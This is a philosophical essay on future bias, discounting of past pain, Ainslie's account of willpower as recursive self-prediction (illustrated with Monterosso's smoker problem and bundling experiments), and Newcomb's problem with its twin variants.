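Miller concludes that if discounting past events is rationally permissible, the structure of time itself doesn't make it so. She is less confident about the last two justifications, and says that people who don't share her intuitions may have reason to accept one or both. Those who do share her intuitions could still hold that these factors justify the bias in combination with something else. The bias may also be impermissible, in which case nothing justifies it.

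The bias might instead depend on how a person's selves are related. Karhu (2022) suggests that we may care more about our future selves because their experiences depend on ours, while ours don't depend on theirs. Podgorski agrees that the dependence runs only one way but doesn't see why that should matter. His students' beliefs depend on his, and his depend on his teachers', but this gives him no reason to care more about his students than about his teachers. He adds that if we think of selves as people we can be close to, our past selves should come first, because we know them better and they have done things for us. This supports Pettigrew's idea of gratitude to past selves, though it doesn't show that we owe them anything.

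### Does the bias leave people worse off?

Parfit thought that future bias is bad for us. Someone without it could enjoy looking back on pleasures as much as looking forward to them, and would mind growing old less. But Parfit denied that this makes the bias irrational, since grief also makes us unhappy and that doesn't make it irrational.

In 2011, Dougherty tried to show that the bias toward the future can lead people to act against their own interests. In Podgorski's version, Dolores has an equal chance of a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. She is averse to risk, so she will put up with something slightly unpleasant to narrow the gap between the two outcomes. Before Monday, she can take a nasty-tasting pill that shortens the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthens the Wednesday one by ten. On Tuesday, she can't remember whether she has had an operation,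 and she can take a second nasty pill. It shortens a Wednesday operation by ten minutes, but if she had the Monday one, it gives her ten minutes of equally intense pain on Wednesday.

| Minutes of pain | No pills | First pill only | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If her operation is on Monday** | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| **If her operation is on Wednesday** | 60 | 70 | 60 |

She takes the first pill because it brings the two possible amounts of pain closer together, from 120 or 60 minutes to 110 or 70. By Tuesday she no longer cares about any pain she had on Monday, so she sees herself as facing either no pain or 70 minutes of it. The second pill changes that to 10 or 60 minutes, which are closer together, so she takes it too. She ends up with the same amount of pain she would have had without the pills, and has also had to swallow two nasty-tasting pills.

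Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) argue against future bias using regret instead of risk. Jack wins a free meal at a French restaurant and can have it on any night that week. If he goes on Monday, by Tuesday he will wish it were still to come. The same is true of every night except the last, so to avoid regret he must wait until then. Greene and Sullivan think he would have to wait even if the food were much worse by then, which is absurd. They think it is reasonable to want to avoid regret, so they conclude that the problem is future bias.

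Podgorski replies that if the last meal would be worse, Jack will regret choosing it straight away, while all the meals are still ahead of him. If the meals are equally good, waiting is not absurd. He also doubts that avoiding regret should outweigh everything else, and borrows a case from Pettigrew in which you choose between two pills. One comes with lemon sorbet and makes you love it, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The other comes with the ice cream and makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. Only the second choice avoids regret, but it leaves you eating something you hate.

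His main doubt about Dolores is whether losing out through a series of choices shows that someone is irrational. A woman who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday might pay to swap her orange for an apple and then pay to swap back. She loses money, but we don't usually think that changing one's tastes is irrational. Dolores also never chooses between taking both pills and taking neither, because at each point she controls only one of the two choices.

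Another argument doesn't depend on risk or regret. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) describes Victoria, for whom five hours of past pain or pleasure matter as much as one hour in the future. She decides that five unpleasant hours clearing rubbish from a riverbank will be her fair share. Once she has done them, they seem no worse than one future hour, so she decides she hasn't done enough and goes back to work. Later she eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay what the meal is worth to them. Beforehand she would have paid $50, but afterwards she leaves $10.

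Dougherty thinks we should value a pleasure or pain at the same amount of money or other goods whether it is past or future. Someone might agree but still prefer pleasures to be in the future rather than the past. Dougherty argues that this is incoherent. Suppose Victoria always values a minute of a meal at a dollar. Then a minute just past is as good to her as a dollar, and a dollar is as good to her as a minute still to come. So the past minute should be as good to her as the future one, and she has no future bias.

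One could reply that the price of a meal, or a fair share of work, needn't depend on how much the diner or volunteer currently cares about it. Victoria has done five hours of work, even if they hardly trouble her now. But if she does let her present feelings decide what is fair, she will also undervalue what an earlier self gave up for her.

Dougherty allows that the pressure for a fixed rate might be weaker if past and future selves were different people. But Victoria can't use this to dismiss her earlier hardship. If the volunteer was somebody else, the five hours of pain were another person's, and Victoria's bias about her own pains doesn't apply to them.

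Podgorski concludes that none of the arguments for or against future bias settles the matter. He finds no good case that rationality requires the bias, so at best it is permissible. Whether it is permissible depends mainly on whether we need reasons for what we want. If we do, Parfit's patient has a problem, because nobody can say why it should matter that a pain is past. If Hume was right that we don't, the patient isn't making a mistake. Podgorski also thinks intuitions may be the best evidence available, which makes it more important to find out what people's intuitions are and where they come from.

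### What people say they would prefer

In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 325 adults to imagine having a disease with two forms, both fully curable. One requires an hour of intensely painful treatment that the patient will remember. The other requires ten hours of it, which the patient will never remember. They told some participants that the treatment was over and others that it was still to come. They asked some which patient they would rather be, and others what they hoped a nurse would tell them. The table shows how many preferred the ten forgotten hours.

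| | Hoped for this news | Would rather be this patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Treatment already over** | 33 of 81 (41%) | 22 of 81 (27%) |
| **Treatment still to come** | 11 of 79 (14%) | 8 of 84 (10%) |

People were more willing to accept the longer pain when it was past, so they seem to discount past pain. But most still didn't prefer the ten forgotten hours once the treatment was over. If past pain didn't matter to them at all, most should have, because the remembered hour leaves unpleasant memories. Some may dislike a gap in their memory, which would hide a stronger tendency to discount past pain.

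In a second experiment, the researchers asked 89 adults only about past treatment and let them say that they had no preference. Forty-two hoped for the remembered hour, 29 for the ten forgotten hours, and 18 had no preference. The researchers then lengthened the forgotten treatment. About 60 per cent of the 29 had changed their minds by 25 hours, but about a quarter said they never would, even at 100 hours. Shardlow and colleagues regard this last group, about 8 per cent of the sample, as the most likely to be completely indifferent to past pain. Parfit believed that most people shared his indifference to it.

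The experiment also suggests that forgetting matters in its own right. Ten of the 29 said their main reason was that a pain they couldn't remember had in some sense not happened to them, while only seven chose the reason that the pain was over. In an earlier study by the same group, most adults hoped for ten painful events in their past rather than one in their future if they would never remember them. If their memories were about to return, they had no clear preference. This doesn't refute Parfit, because painful memories still to come are future pains. But some people who share his verdict about the hospital may be responding to a break in memory, which he elsewhere treats as a reason to speak of a new self.

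### Finished pains and unfinished projects

Parfit doesn't extend future bias to events that bring pride or shame, which he says "gild or stain our picture of our lives". Suppose the nurse doesn't know which of two novelists you are. One published a fine novel last year, and the other will publish a mediocre one next year. Many of us would hope to be the first, even though her success is past. Dougherty reports that David Brink similarly thinks he might prefer a smaller disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past. Brink's remark suggests an objection to future bias, since it seems arbitrary to be biased about pains but not about disgrace.

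A defender can answer that pains and achievements are good or bad in different ways. A pain is bad mainly because of how it feels, and once it is over nobody feels it. A novel isn't good because of how its author felt while writing it. In Parfit's example of a wish that has nothing to do with his own pleasure or pain, he parted in anger from a friend who is now dying abroad, and he has written to ask her forgiveness. A week later he doesn't know whether she is still alive. He wants her to have received the letter before she died, and he doesn't mind whether this has already happened or is still to come.

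As Kauppinen argues, later events can still make past work a success or a failure, but they can't make a past hour in the dentist's chair hurt less. Future bias could therefore allow Blandine to give no weight to the boredom of practising scales or the evenings she missed with friends, if those were her own losses, but not to ignore what the practice was for. That is awkward for Pettigrew, whose principle gives past selves a claim because of what they sacrificed, since much of what she sacrificed was pleasure that is now past.

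## A smoker who is told what she will do in future

While Parfit's patient wants to know about his past, a smoker in Ainslie's (2007) *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* learns about her future. Ainslie calls the story Monterosso's problem, after his co-author John Monterosso. The smoker is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. An angel whispers that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whether or not she smokes this one, so resisting seems pointless. Resisting also seems pointless if the angel whispers instead that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, because one cigarette will do her hardly any harm. When Ainslie asks lecture audiences whether she has an incentive to turn the cigarette down, they answer both versions with a loud no.

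In Ainslie's example, the smoker knows about her future, as a time traveller could, but her situation is otherwise ordinary. Once she has this knowledge, her reason to abstain seems to disappear. Ainslie says the same would happen if the angel fixed her future smoking anywhere in between, say at five cigarettes a day. He infers that an ordinary smoker has a reason to abstain today only because her later choices are still open, and that today's choice matters to them as a precedent.

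### What one cigarette costs

The audiences' answer is slightly too strong. Today's cigarette costs money and does some damage whatever the angel says. Suppose the pleasure of smoking it is worth 5 to her, and the money and damage together count for 2 against it. Then she should smoke it after either message. But if she is having an operation tomorrow morning, the money and damage might count for 6, and she should refuse it after either message. Ainslie's wording for the second version, that there seems to be "little incentive" to abstain, is more accurate than the audiences' no.

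Bulley and Schacter (2021) make a similar point about chocolate in *Increasing resolution in the mechanisms of resolve*. Someone may refuse a single piece because she thinks it isn't worth even the small harm it does, without considering what she will eat next week.

So Monterosso's problem supports a narrower conclusion. If a cigarette's benefits outweigh its own drawbacks, any remaining reason to refuse it comes from the cigarettes that might follow. Many smokers are in this position. A pack-a-day smoker smokes about 7,300 cigarettes a year, and hardly any of them does noticeable harm by itself.

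The words "whether or not she smokes this one" also matter. Suppose a visitor from the future told the smoker only that she will be smoking a pack a day next year. She couldn't conclude that resisting today would make no difference, since the prediction might be true because she smokes today and then loses heart. The angel tells her something stronger, that her future smoking doesn't depend on what she does now.

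Real smokers sometimes have similar beliefs about their future without an angel telling them. A smoker who is sure she will never manage to quit sees no reason to try today, and one who is sure she will quit on Monday sees no harm in smoking until then. *On defecting on yourself* retells Ainslie's example of a sober alcoholic who thinks the best future he can imagine has one last binge today and sobriety from tomorrow. But after the binge, he has less reason to believe he will be sober tomorrow, and even less if he has just wasted a natural fresh start, such as the new year.

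### Why a series of choices looks different

If the smoker wants to quit, why does she need a precedent to stop her from smoking? Ainslie's answer begins with the way people and animals value delayed rewards. In many experiments, the value of a reward has fallen roughly in inverse proportion to its delay, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. The psychologist James Mazur put it in a simple formula:

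$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

*V* is what the reward is worth to her now, *A* is its size, *D* is the delay before it arrives, and *k* measures how impatient she is.

Suppose someone with a *k* of 0.5 per day can have 7 now or 10 tomorrow. The 7 is worth 7 to her, and the 10 is worth 10/1.5, or 6.67, so she takes the 7. A week earlier, the 7 would have been seven days away and worth 1.56, and the 10 would have been eight days away and worth 2, so she would have preferred to wait for the 10. With these figures, her preference reverses eight hours before the smaller reward is due. Schelling's dieter, who on Sunday would like to forbid Wednesday's dessert, could be another example of this reversal.

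Standard economic theory assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. If a day's wait always takes a third off, 10 tomorrow is again worth 6.67 today, and the person again takes the 7. But her preference never reverses, because even a week or a year earlier the 10 is worth about 95 per cent as much as the 7 that comes a day before it.

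Suppose the first person faces this choice once a week for five weeks and has to make all five choices today. Here is what each reward is worth to her now.

| | 7 on the day | 10 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| **This week** | 7.00 | 6.67 |
| **Week 2** | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| **Week 3** | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| **Week 4** | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| **Week 5** | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| **Total, before rounding** | 10.51 | 11.32 |

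She now prefers the larger rewards, although she is as impatient as before. The smaller reward is worth more to her only this week, when it is immediate. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so in later weeks an extra day's wait reduces a reward's value only slightly. Even two weeks would be enough to change her choice, since the smaller rewards would total 8.56 and the larger ones 8.67. Exponential discounting can never produce this change. If every 10 is worth 95 per cent of its 7, then any number of 10s are worth 95 per cent of the same number of 7s.

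Ainslie calls this bundling. He thinks it explains the advice, which he finds in Aristotle and Kant, to choose by general principles instead of case by case. But in ordinary life nobody makes all five choices at once. Next week she will be free to choose again, and that changes which plan looks best to her today.

| | She takes 10 in every later week | She takes 7 in every later week |
|---|---|---|
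| **10 this week** | 11.32 | 10.17 |
| **7 this week** | 11.65 | 10.51 |

When the angel has told the smoker what she will do in future, she does better by 0.33 if she takes the 7 now, whatever she does later. Each column corresponds to one of the angel's messages. She would most like to take 7 this week and 10 from then on, like the drinker who wants one last binge. But next week the choice will look the same to her as it does now.

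She has a reason to take the 10 if doing so makes her more likely to keep taking it. The later 10s are worth 1.15 more to her today than the later 7s. Assuming for simplicity that she will take either all of the later 10s or none, giving up 0.33 is worthwhile if it makes her at least 29 percentage points more likely to take them. If the angel has fixed her later choices, nothing she does today can change them, and she should take the 7.

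By willpower, Ainslie means keeping a resolution in the face of temptation. He thinks we do this by seeing the present choice as a test case for later ones. A smoker who sees today's cigarette as a sign of what she will do later has more at stake than one cigarette, and on his theory that can be enough to change her choice, without a separate force overruling her motives. Some psychologists instead compare willpower to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with practice, and some philosophers think of it as skill at not reopening decisions.

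Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, compares her to a legislator with an unpopular proposal. The legislator can attach the proposal to a larger bill that most members want, just as the smoker can treat today's abstention as part of giving up smoking. Ainslie calls this resolve. The legislator could also refuse to let opponents speak while holding the floor. Ainslie calls the personal equivalent suppression, which includes the smoker's efforts to keep her mind off the cigarette. He thinks suppression is unstable, and that choosing consistently over a long period depends on resolve.

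The smoker also has to decide which choices count as evidence of what she will do in future. If she smokes one cigarette at her sister's wedding, she may be able to tell herself that weddings are special and that she has learned nothing about how she will act on ordinary days. If she breaks a diet, she may wonder whether she has also weakened her resolution not to smoke. Ainslie thinks people need clear criteria for what counts as a lapse, since otherwise every temptation will look like an exception. He also thinks people can take this too far, and he counts the rigid self-control of anorexia among the disorders of the will.

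### Dimes and dollars

Ainslie uses a game to show how choices made one at a time can support or undermine one another. He tells a lecture audience that he will go along the rows, starting at the front, and ask each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". If someone says "cooperate", everyone in the audience gets a dime. If she says "defect", she gets a dollar and nobody else gets anything. He tells them that he will stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played, and that their only aim should be to make as much money as they can for themselves.

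If exactly twenty people play and all of them cooperate, each gets $2. If they all defect, each gets $1. But whoever is speaking can always get 90 cents more by taking the dollar than by taking the dime, so she can gain from cooperating only through its effect on later players. Each later player who cooperates because of her brings her 10 cents, so she gains only if there are more than nine of them.

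The unpredictable ending is important because if everyone knew that the twentieth player was the last, she would take the dollar, since nobody would come after her. The nineteenth would then gain nothing by setting her an example, so he would take it too. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier player, back to the front row. People trying to quit smoking don't usually know which temptation will be their last. A smoker who did know, because she had only a day to live, would be in much the same position as the one the angel visits.

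A player in the audience can be in much the same position as the smoker who hears the angel's message. She should take the dollar if she is sure that everyone after her will cooperate whatever she does, or if she is sure that they will all defect. Cooperating makes sense only if she thinks the others are still undecided and will notice what she does.

Nobody has any reason to punish a defector, because her turn is over. Yet she may lose money by defecting. Suppose thirty people play, the first four cooperate, and the sixth player correctly expects 24 more after her. If she thinks that cooperating would make each of them 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, she can expect it to lead 12 more of them to do so. That is worth $1.20 to her, more than the 90 cents she gives up. But if the fifth player has just defected, the sixth may think that the pattern is breaking down and that she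 can raise each person's chances by only 25 points. Cooperating would then lead only 6 more people to cooperate, which is worth 60 cents to her, so she defects. The seventh player now has even less reason to be hopeful. By taking the dollar, the fifth player may have lost up to $2.50, a dime from each of the 25 people after her, although they were all thinking only of their own money.

Something similar can happen to a person on her own. If the smoker lapses today, she will remember it tomorrow and think it less likely that she can quit. Abstaining tomorrow will then seem less worthwhile, so she will be more likely to smoke. She can foresee this today, which gives her a reason not to lapse. Ainslie calls the process recursive because what she expects to do later affects what she does now, which in turn affects what she expects.

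This also answers part of Bratman's objection that nobody can cooperate with an earlier self who is already gone. A player cooperates because she wants the people in the rows behind her to cooperate, not to repay the people in front. Similarly, a smoker can abstain on Wednesday because she abstained on Tuesday without thinking that she owes her Tuesday self anything. Her success on Tuesday makes it more likely that abstaining on Wednesday will help her keep abstaining.

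The players, like Hume's farmers, are still there when the later rewards come, whereas an earlier self is not. But Ainslie's argument requires only that the smoker cares now about what will happen later, though she discounts it. She loses something as soon as she lapses, because she can no longer look forward to being a non-smoker with the same confidence.

When Ainslie ran the game with lecture audiences and with patients in rehabilitation for substance abuse, many players said afterwards that they had been thinking about how they would look to the others, not just about the money. A player's move could also affect her image of herself as a cooperative person. The game therefore shows how such a situation could work, but it is a poor way to measure how much people care about precedents.

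### Testing the two halves of the theory

Ainslie divides his theory into two claims. The first is that people are more willing to wait for larger rewards when they make a whole series of choices at once. The second is that people create such a series for themselves by seeing their present choice as a sign of later ones. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a choice between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger sum a week later, once a week for five weeks. The students chose the larger sum substantially more often when they had to make all five choices at once. The effect was greater when the reward was pizza instead of money.

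Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, report a similar result with eight rats. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as much as a fixed amount three seconds later. In one condition the rat chose on every trial, and in the other each choice determined what it got on three trials in a row. All eight rats were more willing to wait when one choice covered three trials. The rats presumably had no principles about waiting, so the effect doesn't depend on human culture.

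In the studies with people, choosing for a series had also meant choosing between larger totals, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021) removed this complication in *Choice bundling, unpacked* by keeping the totals the same. They asked 252 American adults online to make hypothetical choices between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine equal instalments. They then looked for the delay at which people found the two options equally good. The analysis excluded 30 people who failed an attention check.

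| Instalments | Delay people would accept for the larger reward |
|---|---|
| **One** | 266 days |
| **Three** | 443 days |
| **Nine** | 715 days |

When there were several instalments, this was both the wait for the first and the gap between each one and the next. On average, the results were close to Stein and Madden's predictions, which they calculated by adding up hyperbolically discounted values. But people varied too much for the researchers to show that the predictions and results were equivalent.

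Most of this work concerns gains, whereas a smoker risks losing her health. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that bundling had a larger effect on how cigarette smokers valued delayed losses than delayed gains. However, the losses were of money, which is easier to divide into instalments than lung disease.

Some economists doubt that people discount hyperbolically. Harrison and Lau suggest in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?* that people may prefer an immediate payment because they don't fully trust the experimenter to pay them later. Delaying both payments makes the same doubt apply to each. Harrison and Lau reanalysed an experiment by Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams that had compared the two methods, and found that discount rates were on average 28 percentage points higher when the earlier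 payment was immediate (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 52). In a large Danish field experiment that delayed both payments, people discounted at about the same rate however long the wait.

Ainslie wrote in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), his reply to Harrison and Lau and other commentators, that he found the evidence for hyperbolic discounting overwhelming. His 2021 article is more guarded about adults and money. In studies that analyze people individually, exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of them better than hyperbolic curves do. He presumes that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned techniques to compensate.

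Harrison and Lau's explanation could also account for some of the bundling results. If people attach a premium to being paid on the spot, then in a series of five choices only the first small payment carries the premium, so the premium counts for less in the total. This wouldn't explain the rats' behaviour very well, since the rats weren't promised anything. In any case, Monterosso's problem doesn't require discounting to be exactly hyperbolic. A smoker needs a precedent if an immediate cigarette has some pull that a distant one lacks.

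The claim about self-prediction is harder to test, because an experimenter can't directly control what people expect of themselves. Kirby and Guastello came closest by telling some students that their present choice might be a sign of what they would choose later, while leaving them free to choose again each week. Ainslie reports that this made them choose the larger reward more often, though the effect was smaller than that of making all five choices at once. Stein and Madden, more cautiously, say that the suggestion significantly affected choices about food, but that its effect on choices about money was not significant.

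In a later study, *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues offered 30 regular smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one, and paid them what they chose. One group chose freely each time, a second received a suggestion at the start to treat each decision as part of a series, and a third made a single opening choice that settled all four. Smokers chose the larger sums more often if they had received the suggestion or had to choose for the whole series, and this preference grew with experience. Non-smokers showed neither effect. The researchers had expected non-smokers to benefit less, reasoning that they already tend to think in terms of a series. If the groups were of equal size, there were only about ten smokers in each, and the researchers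 said that the finding needed replicating.

Three of the four bundling experiments in the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* had positive results. This is encouraging for Ainslie, but participants may simply take an experimenter's suggestion as a hint about which choice is sensible.

In 2002, Monterosso, Ainslie and two colleagues had pairs of people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and sometimes gave players false information about what their partner had just done. Players who had been cooperating and heard that their partner had defected changed their behaviour more, and for longer, than players who had been defecting and heard that their partner had cooperated. People often notice the same imbalance in their own resolutions, where one lapse can do more damage than one success can repair. But the study shows how people respond to a partner, so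 it supports the theory only if people respond to their own record in the same way.

Ainslie also interviewed people who were trying to break a bad habit, and asked them whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow. They were almost as likely to say no as yes. He concludes that people know surprisingly little about how their willpower works. A sceptic could instead take the answers at face value. If nearly half of these people don't think a lapse matters for tomorrow, it is hard to see how the fear of setting a bad precedent could be what holds them back today.

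### Is it bargaining, or only prediction?

Even if Ainslie is right about precedents, the smoker may not be bargaining with herself. She looks at her record and forecasts what she will do, much as she might forecast the behaviour of a colleague who is often late. If she smokes today, the forecast gets worse, which gives her a reason not to, but nobody has made an offer or accepted one. On this view, comparing her present and future selves to two bargaining parties adds nothing to the idea that people learn about themselves from what they do.

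Ainslie replies, in part, that his model doesn't need separate parties. The behavioural psychologist Howard Rachlin had objected that the model involves parts of a person interacting with one another. In *Intention isn't indivisible*, Ainslie and Gault (1997) deny this and say that the model explains features of ordinary self-control that Rachlin's theory, which is about patterns of behaviour, does not predict.

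He also uses "bargaining" in a quite limited sense. His model is what Schelling called limited warfare, in which the parties share some aims and dispute others. Two hostile countries can both refrain from using nuclear weapons because each expects the other to hold back only as long as it does the same. They need no treaty and may not even be talking to each other.

In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie argues that people come to see similar choices as moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they play by predicting their own behavior. Seeing the present choice as a test case gives them extra motivation, which they experience as willpower. A smoker's prediction about herself therefore helps determine whether she smokes, whereas predicting that a colleague will be late has no effect on when the colleague arrives.

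I think this reply is correct but limited. The earlier table of four outcomes shows a conflict, because each week the person would like to take the 7 herself and have all her later selves take the 10. This conflict is why she needs a precedent, and a plain forecast leaves it out. But the same table also describes one woman whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. Ainslie's evidence doesn't favour a series of selves over a single agent, and his theory works with either.

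It also gives the selves no obligations. Nobody has agreed to anything, so if the smoker lapses on Wednesday, she hasn't broken a promise to the self who resolved on Sunday to quit. She has been imprudent, because she is now less likely to get something she wants, and she can regret that without thinking she has treated anybody unfairly. A person who never made a resolution can have the same reason to avoid a bad precedent.

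A reader of *On defecting on yourself* rejects the idea of conflict between his selves, because he regards himself as a single entity spread out in time, whose parts should no more conflict than his left and right hands. He thinks that putting off the gym until next week does hurt, because he would spend another week not being the person he wants to be. If the smoker felt this way, she would have a reason to refuse the cigarette even after the angel had told her the future, since she would value being a non-smoker today. This describes someone who has settled the matter well, but it is less help to a person whose preferences reverse eight hours before the reward arrives, because she already knows that her selves ought not to conflict.

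Other critics worry that no evidence could count against the theory. Rachlin wrote in *Problems with internalization* (2005) that the theory becomes less testable the more Ainslie takes concepts that get their meaning from behaviour and its consequences and places them inside the person's head. Bulley and Schacter imagine careful experiments showing that people resist temptation because they foresee the long-term benefits, without any thought of how they will behave in future. Ainslie could reply that these people are predicting their own behaviour without being aware of it, since he allows that the bargaining can be implicit. His remark that people know little about their own willpower makes this reply easy to give.

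Bulley and Schacter suggest a more specific version of the theory, in which people predict their own behaviour by imagining future temptations. If so, they should use the same brain network that they use to remember past lapses. People with damage to the hippocampus, who often find it hard to imagine the future, should then have trouble starting to keep a resolution, though perhaps less trouble maintaining a good habit. If such patients could start as easily as anyone else, that would be evidence against this version of the theory.

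### What a thought experiment can rule out

Because experiments on self-prediction are so difficult, Ainslie relies partly on thought experiments, and he distinguishes two uses of them. Some, such as his lecture-audience game and a story by the philosopher Warren Quinn, only illustrate a possibility. In Quinn's story, a person wears a device that gives electric shocks at levels from 0 (imperceptible) to 1,000 (excruciating). Each week he may permanently raise the level by one in return for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between one level and the next, so he always has a reason to go on, although he would never accept level 1,000 for the full $10 million. Chrisoula Andreou has used the story to explain how someone could become an addict without discounting hyperbolically. Ainslie accepts that it describes a possible mechanism, but says it is not evidence that addiction works this way.

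Other thought experiments can rule out a hypothesis. Some people have claimed that we think in words. Remembering a thought you couldn't find the words for is enough to show that we don't always do so, though it doesn't show what we think in instead. No survey is needed, because everyone has had this experience.

Ainslie thinks Monterosso's problem counts against the hypothesis that a present choice has no necessary motivational connection with future ones. If that were true, telling the smoker about her future would not affect her reasons for not smoking today, yet it seems to remove them. He uses two other puzzles similarly, one about intending to drink a toxin and the other about choosing between two boxes, and interprets both as problems of self-prediction.

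He sets two conditions for such a test. It must fairly sample the process in question, and we must keep what people find intuitive separate from our explanation of it. He borrows the first condition from Daniel Dennett, who complained that philosophers often test our views about freedom on imaginary people with much cruder minds than ours. He illustrates the second with a story by the legal scholar Eric Posner about a prisoner who lives alone in a huge building with every resource except company. We don't envy the prisoner, and Posner's explanation is that he lacks autonomy. But our intuition is only that the prisoner would be lonely, and a lack of intimacy could explain that just as well.

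Ainslie's conclusion about the smoker has a similar weakness. Most of us agree that she has little reason to abstain once her future smoking is fixed. Ainslie explains this by saying that today's choice matters as a precedent, and can't matter through any physical consequences for her later choices. But the angel has made those consequences irrelevant too. If she has to buy a pack to smoke one cigarette today, nineteen will be left on the kitchen table tomorrow, and today's nicotine may have strengthened her craving. Either could lead her to smoke again, and neither is a precedent. If her future smoking is fixed, she has no more reason to worry about them than about the example she is setting. So her relief shows that she cares how today's choice affects later ones, but it doesn't show whether she cares about the precedent or the physical consequences.

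We can change the story to isolate the effect of the precedent. Suppose her later choices are open again, and a friend offers her a single cigarette with a pill that stops it from affecting tomorrow's craving. I think she still has a reason to refuse, probably that tomorrow she will remember having given in. This version supports Ainslie better than his own does, though the intuition is weaker and some people may not share it. He recommends surveying people about such cases. Hundreds have told him that they would take $100 now over $200 in three years, but $200 in nine years over $100 in six, and only experiments showed how common this reversal is.

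Suppose, finally, that the pill also makes her forget the cigarette by morning. Smoking it can no longer discourage her tomorrow, but it might still show her tonight what kind of person she is, and so what she will probably do. Whether that gives her a reason to refuse the cigarette depends on whether an act can be worth doing because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to bring that outcome about.

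## The twin and the two boxes: can a choice settle an earlier one?

If the smoker takes the pill, all she can gain by refusing tonight's cigarette is good news about herself. Philosophers usually discuss choices like hers using Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, the chooser gets news about the past. If getting good news about the past is reason enough to act, a person might have reason to cooperate with an earlier self she can't affect.

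You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday someone whose predictions are usually right predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
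|---|---|---|
| **You take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry explains that Nozick used the example to show that two standard principles can conflict. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, and it seems foolish to refuse an option that is better either way. But if you choose by expected value, weighting each result by its probability, taking only the opaque box looks far better.

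### Two ways of doing the sums

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. If you take only the opaque box, you can expect 1,000,000*p* dollars. If you take both, you get $1,000 for certain, plus the million if she was wrong. The opaque box alone is worth more when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1 - p)$$

This simplifies to *p* > 0.5005, so the predictor has to be only slightly better than a coin toss. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000.

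These sums follow evidential decision theory, on which you should rank acts by how well things are likely to go, given that you perform them. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so you use a higher probability for the million when you value that act. On causal decision theory, you should rank acts by what they bring about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so you must use the same probability for both acts. If you think there is a 1 per cent chance that the million is there, taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever probability you start with.

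Each side has a case that makes the other look foolish. In Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?*, you have a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw there, they would tell you that taking both boxes would leave you richer. But suppose you could first practise with play money as often as you liked. You would find the opaque box full whenever you took only that box and empty whenever you took both. By the end you would probably feel that you were deciding what was in it. Causal theorists reply that people who take one box get rich only because the predictor offered them more to begin with. Causal theorists don't all defend taking both boxes in the same way, though. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* rejects the principle behind the usual argument and gives a different argument for taking both.

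### A twin who moves when you move

Newcomb's problem can arise without a predictor. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) imagines two prisoners in separate cells. Each may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other doesn't take his $1,000. Neither can affect what the other does. For each prisoner, the other's choice serves as the prediction, so the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

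The prisoners don't have to be very alike. Let *r* be the smaller prize divided by the larger one, and *p* the probability that the two choose alike, averaged over the two things a prisoner might do. On evidential theory he should leave the $1,000 if

$$p > \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

With these prizes *r* is 0.001, which gives 0.5005 again. Lewis himself would take the $1,000 even if he were certain that the other prisoner would do the same, because taking it leaves him $1,000 better off whatever the other does.

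Carlsmith thinks this becomes very hard to believe when the likeness is perfect. In his example, you are a deterministic AI system, which always does the same thing given the same starting state and inputs. You want money only for yourself. Someone makes an exact copy of you, places it far away, and gives both of you identical inputs, including a room and a whiteboard. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. No signal could reach the copy before it chooses, so on causal theory you should take the thousand. But the copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are a million each or a thousand each. If you want a particular sentence to appear on the copy's whiteboard, you can just write it on yours. Carlsmith concludes that you control what the copy does, although you don't cause it. Leslie (1991) made a similar argument about a universe with two matching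 halves, where you can kill a bird in the other half by throwing a stone at one in yours. He called this "quasi-causing".

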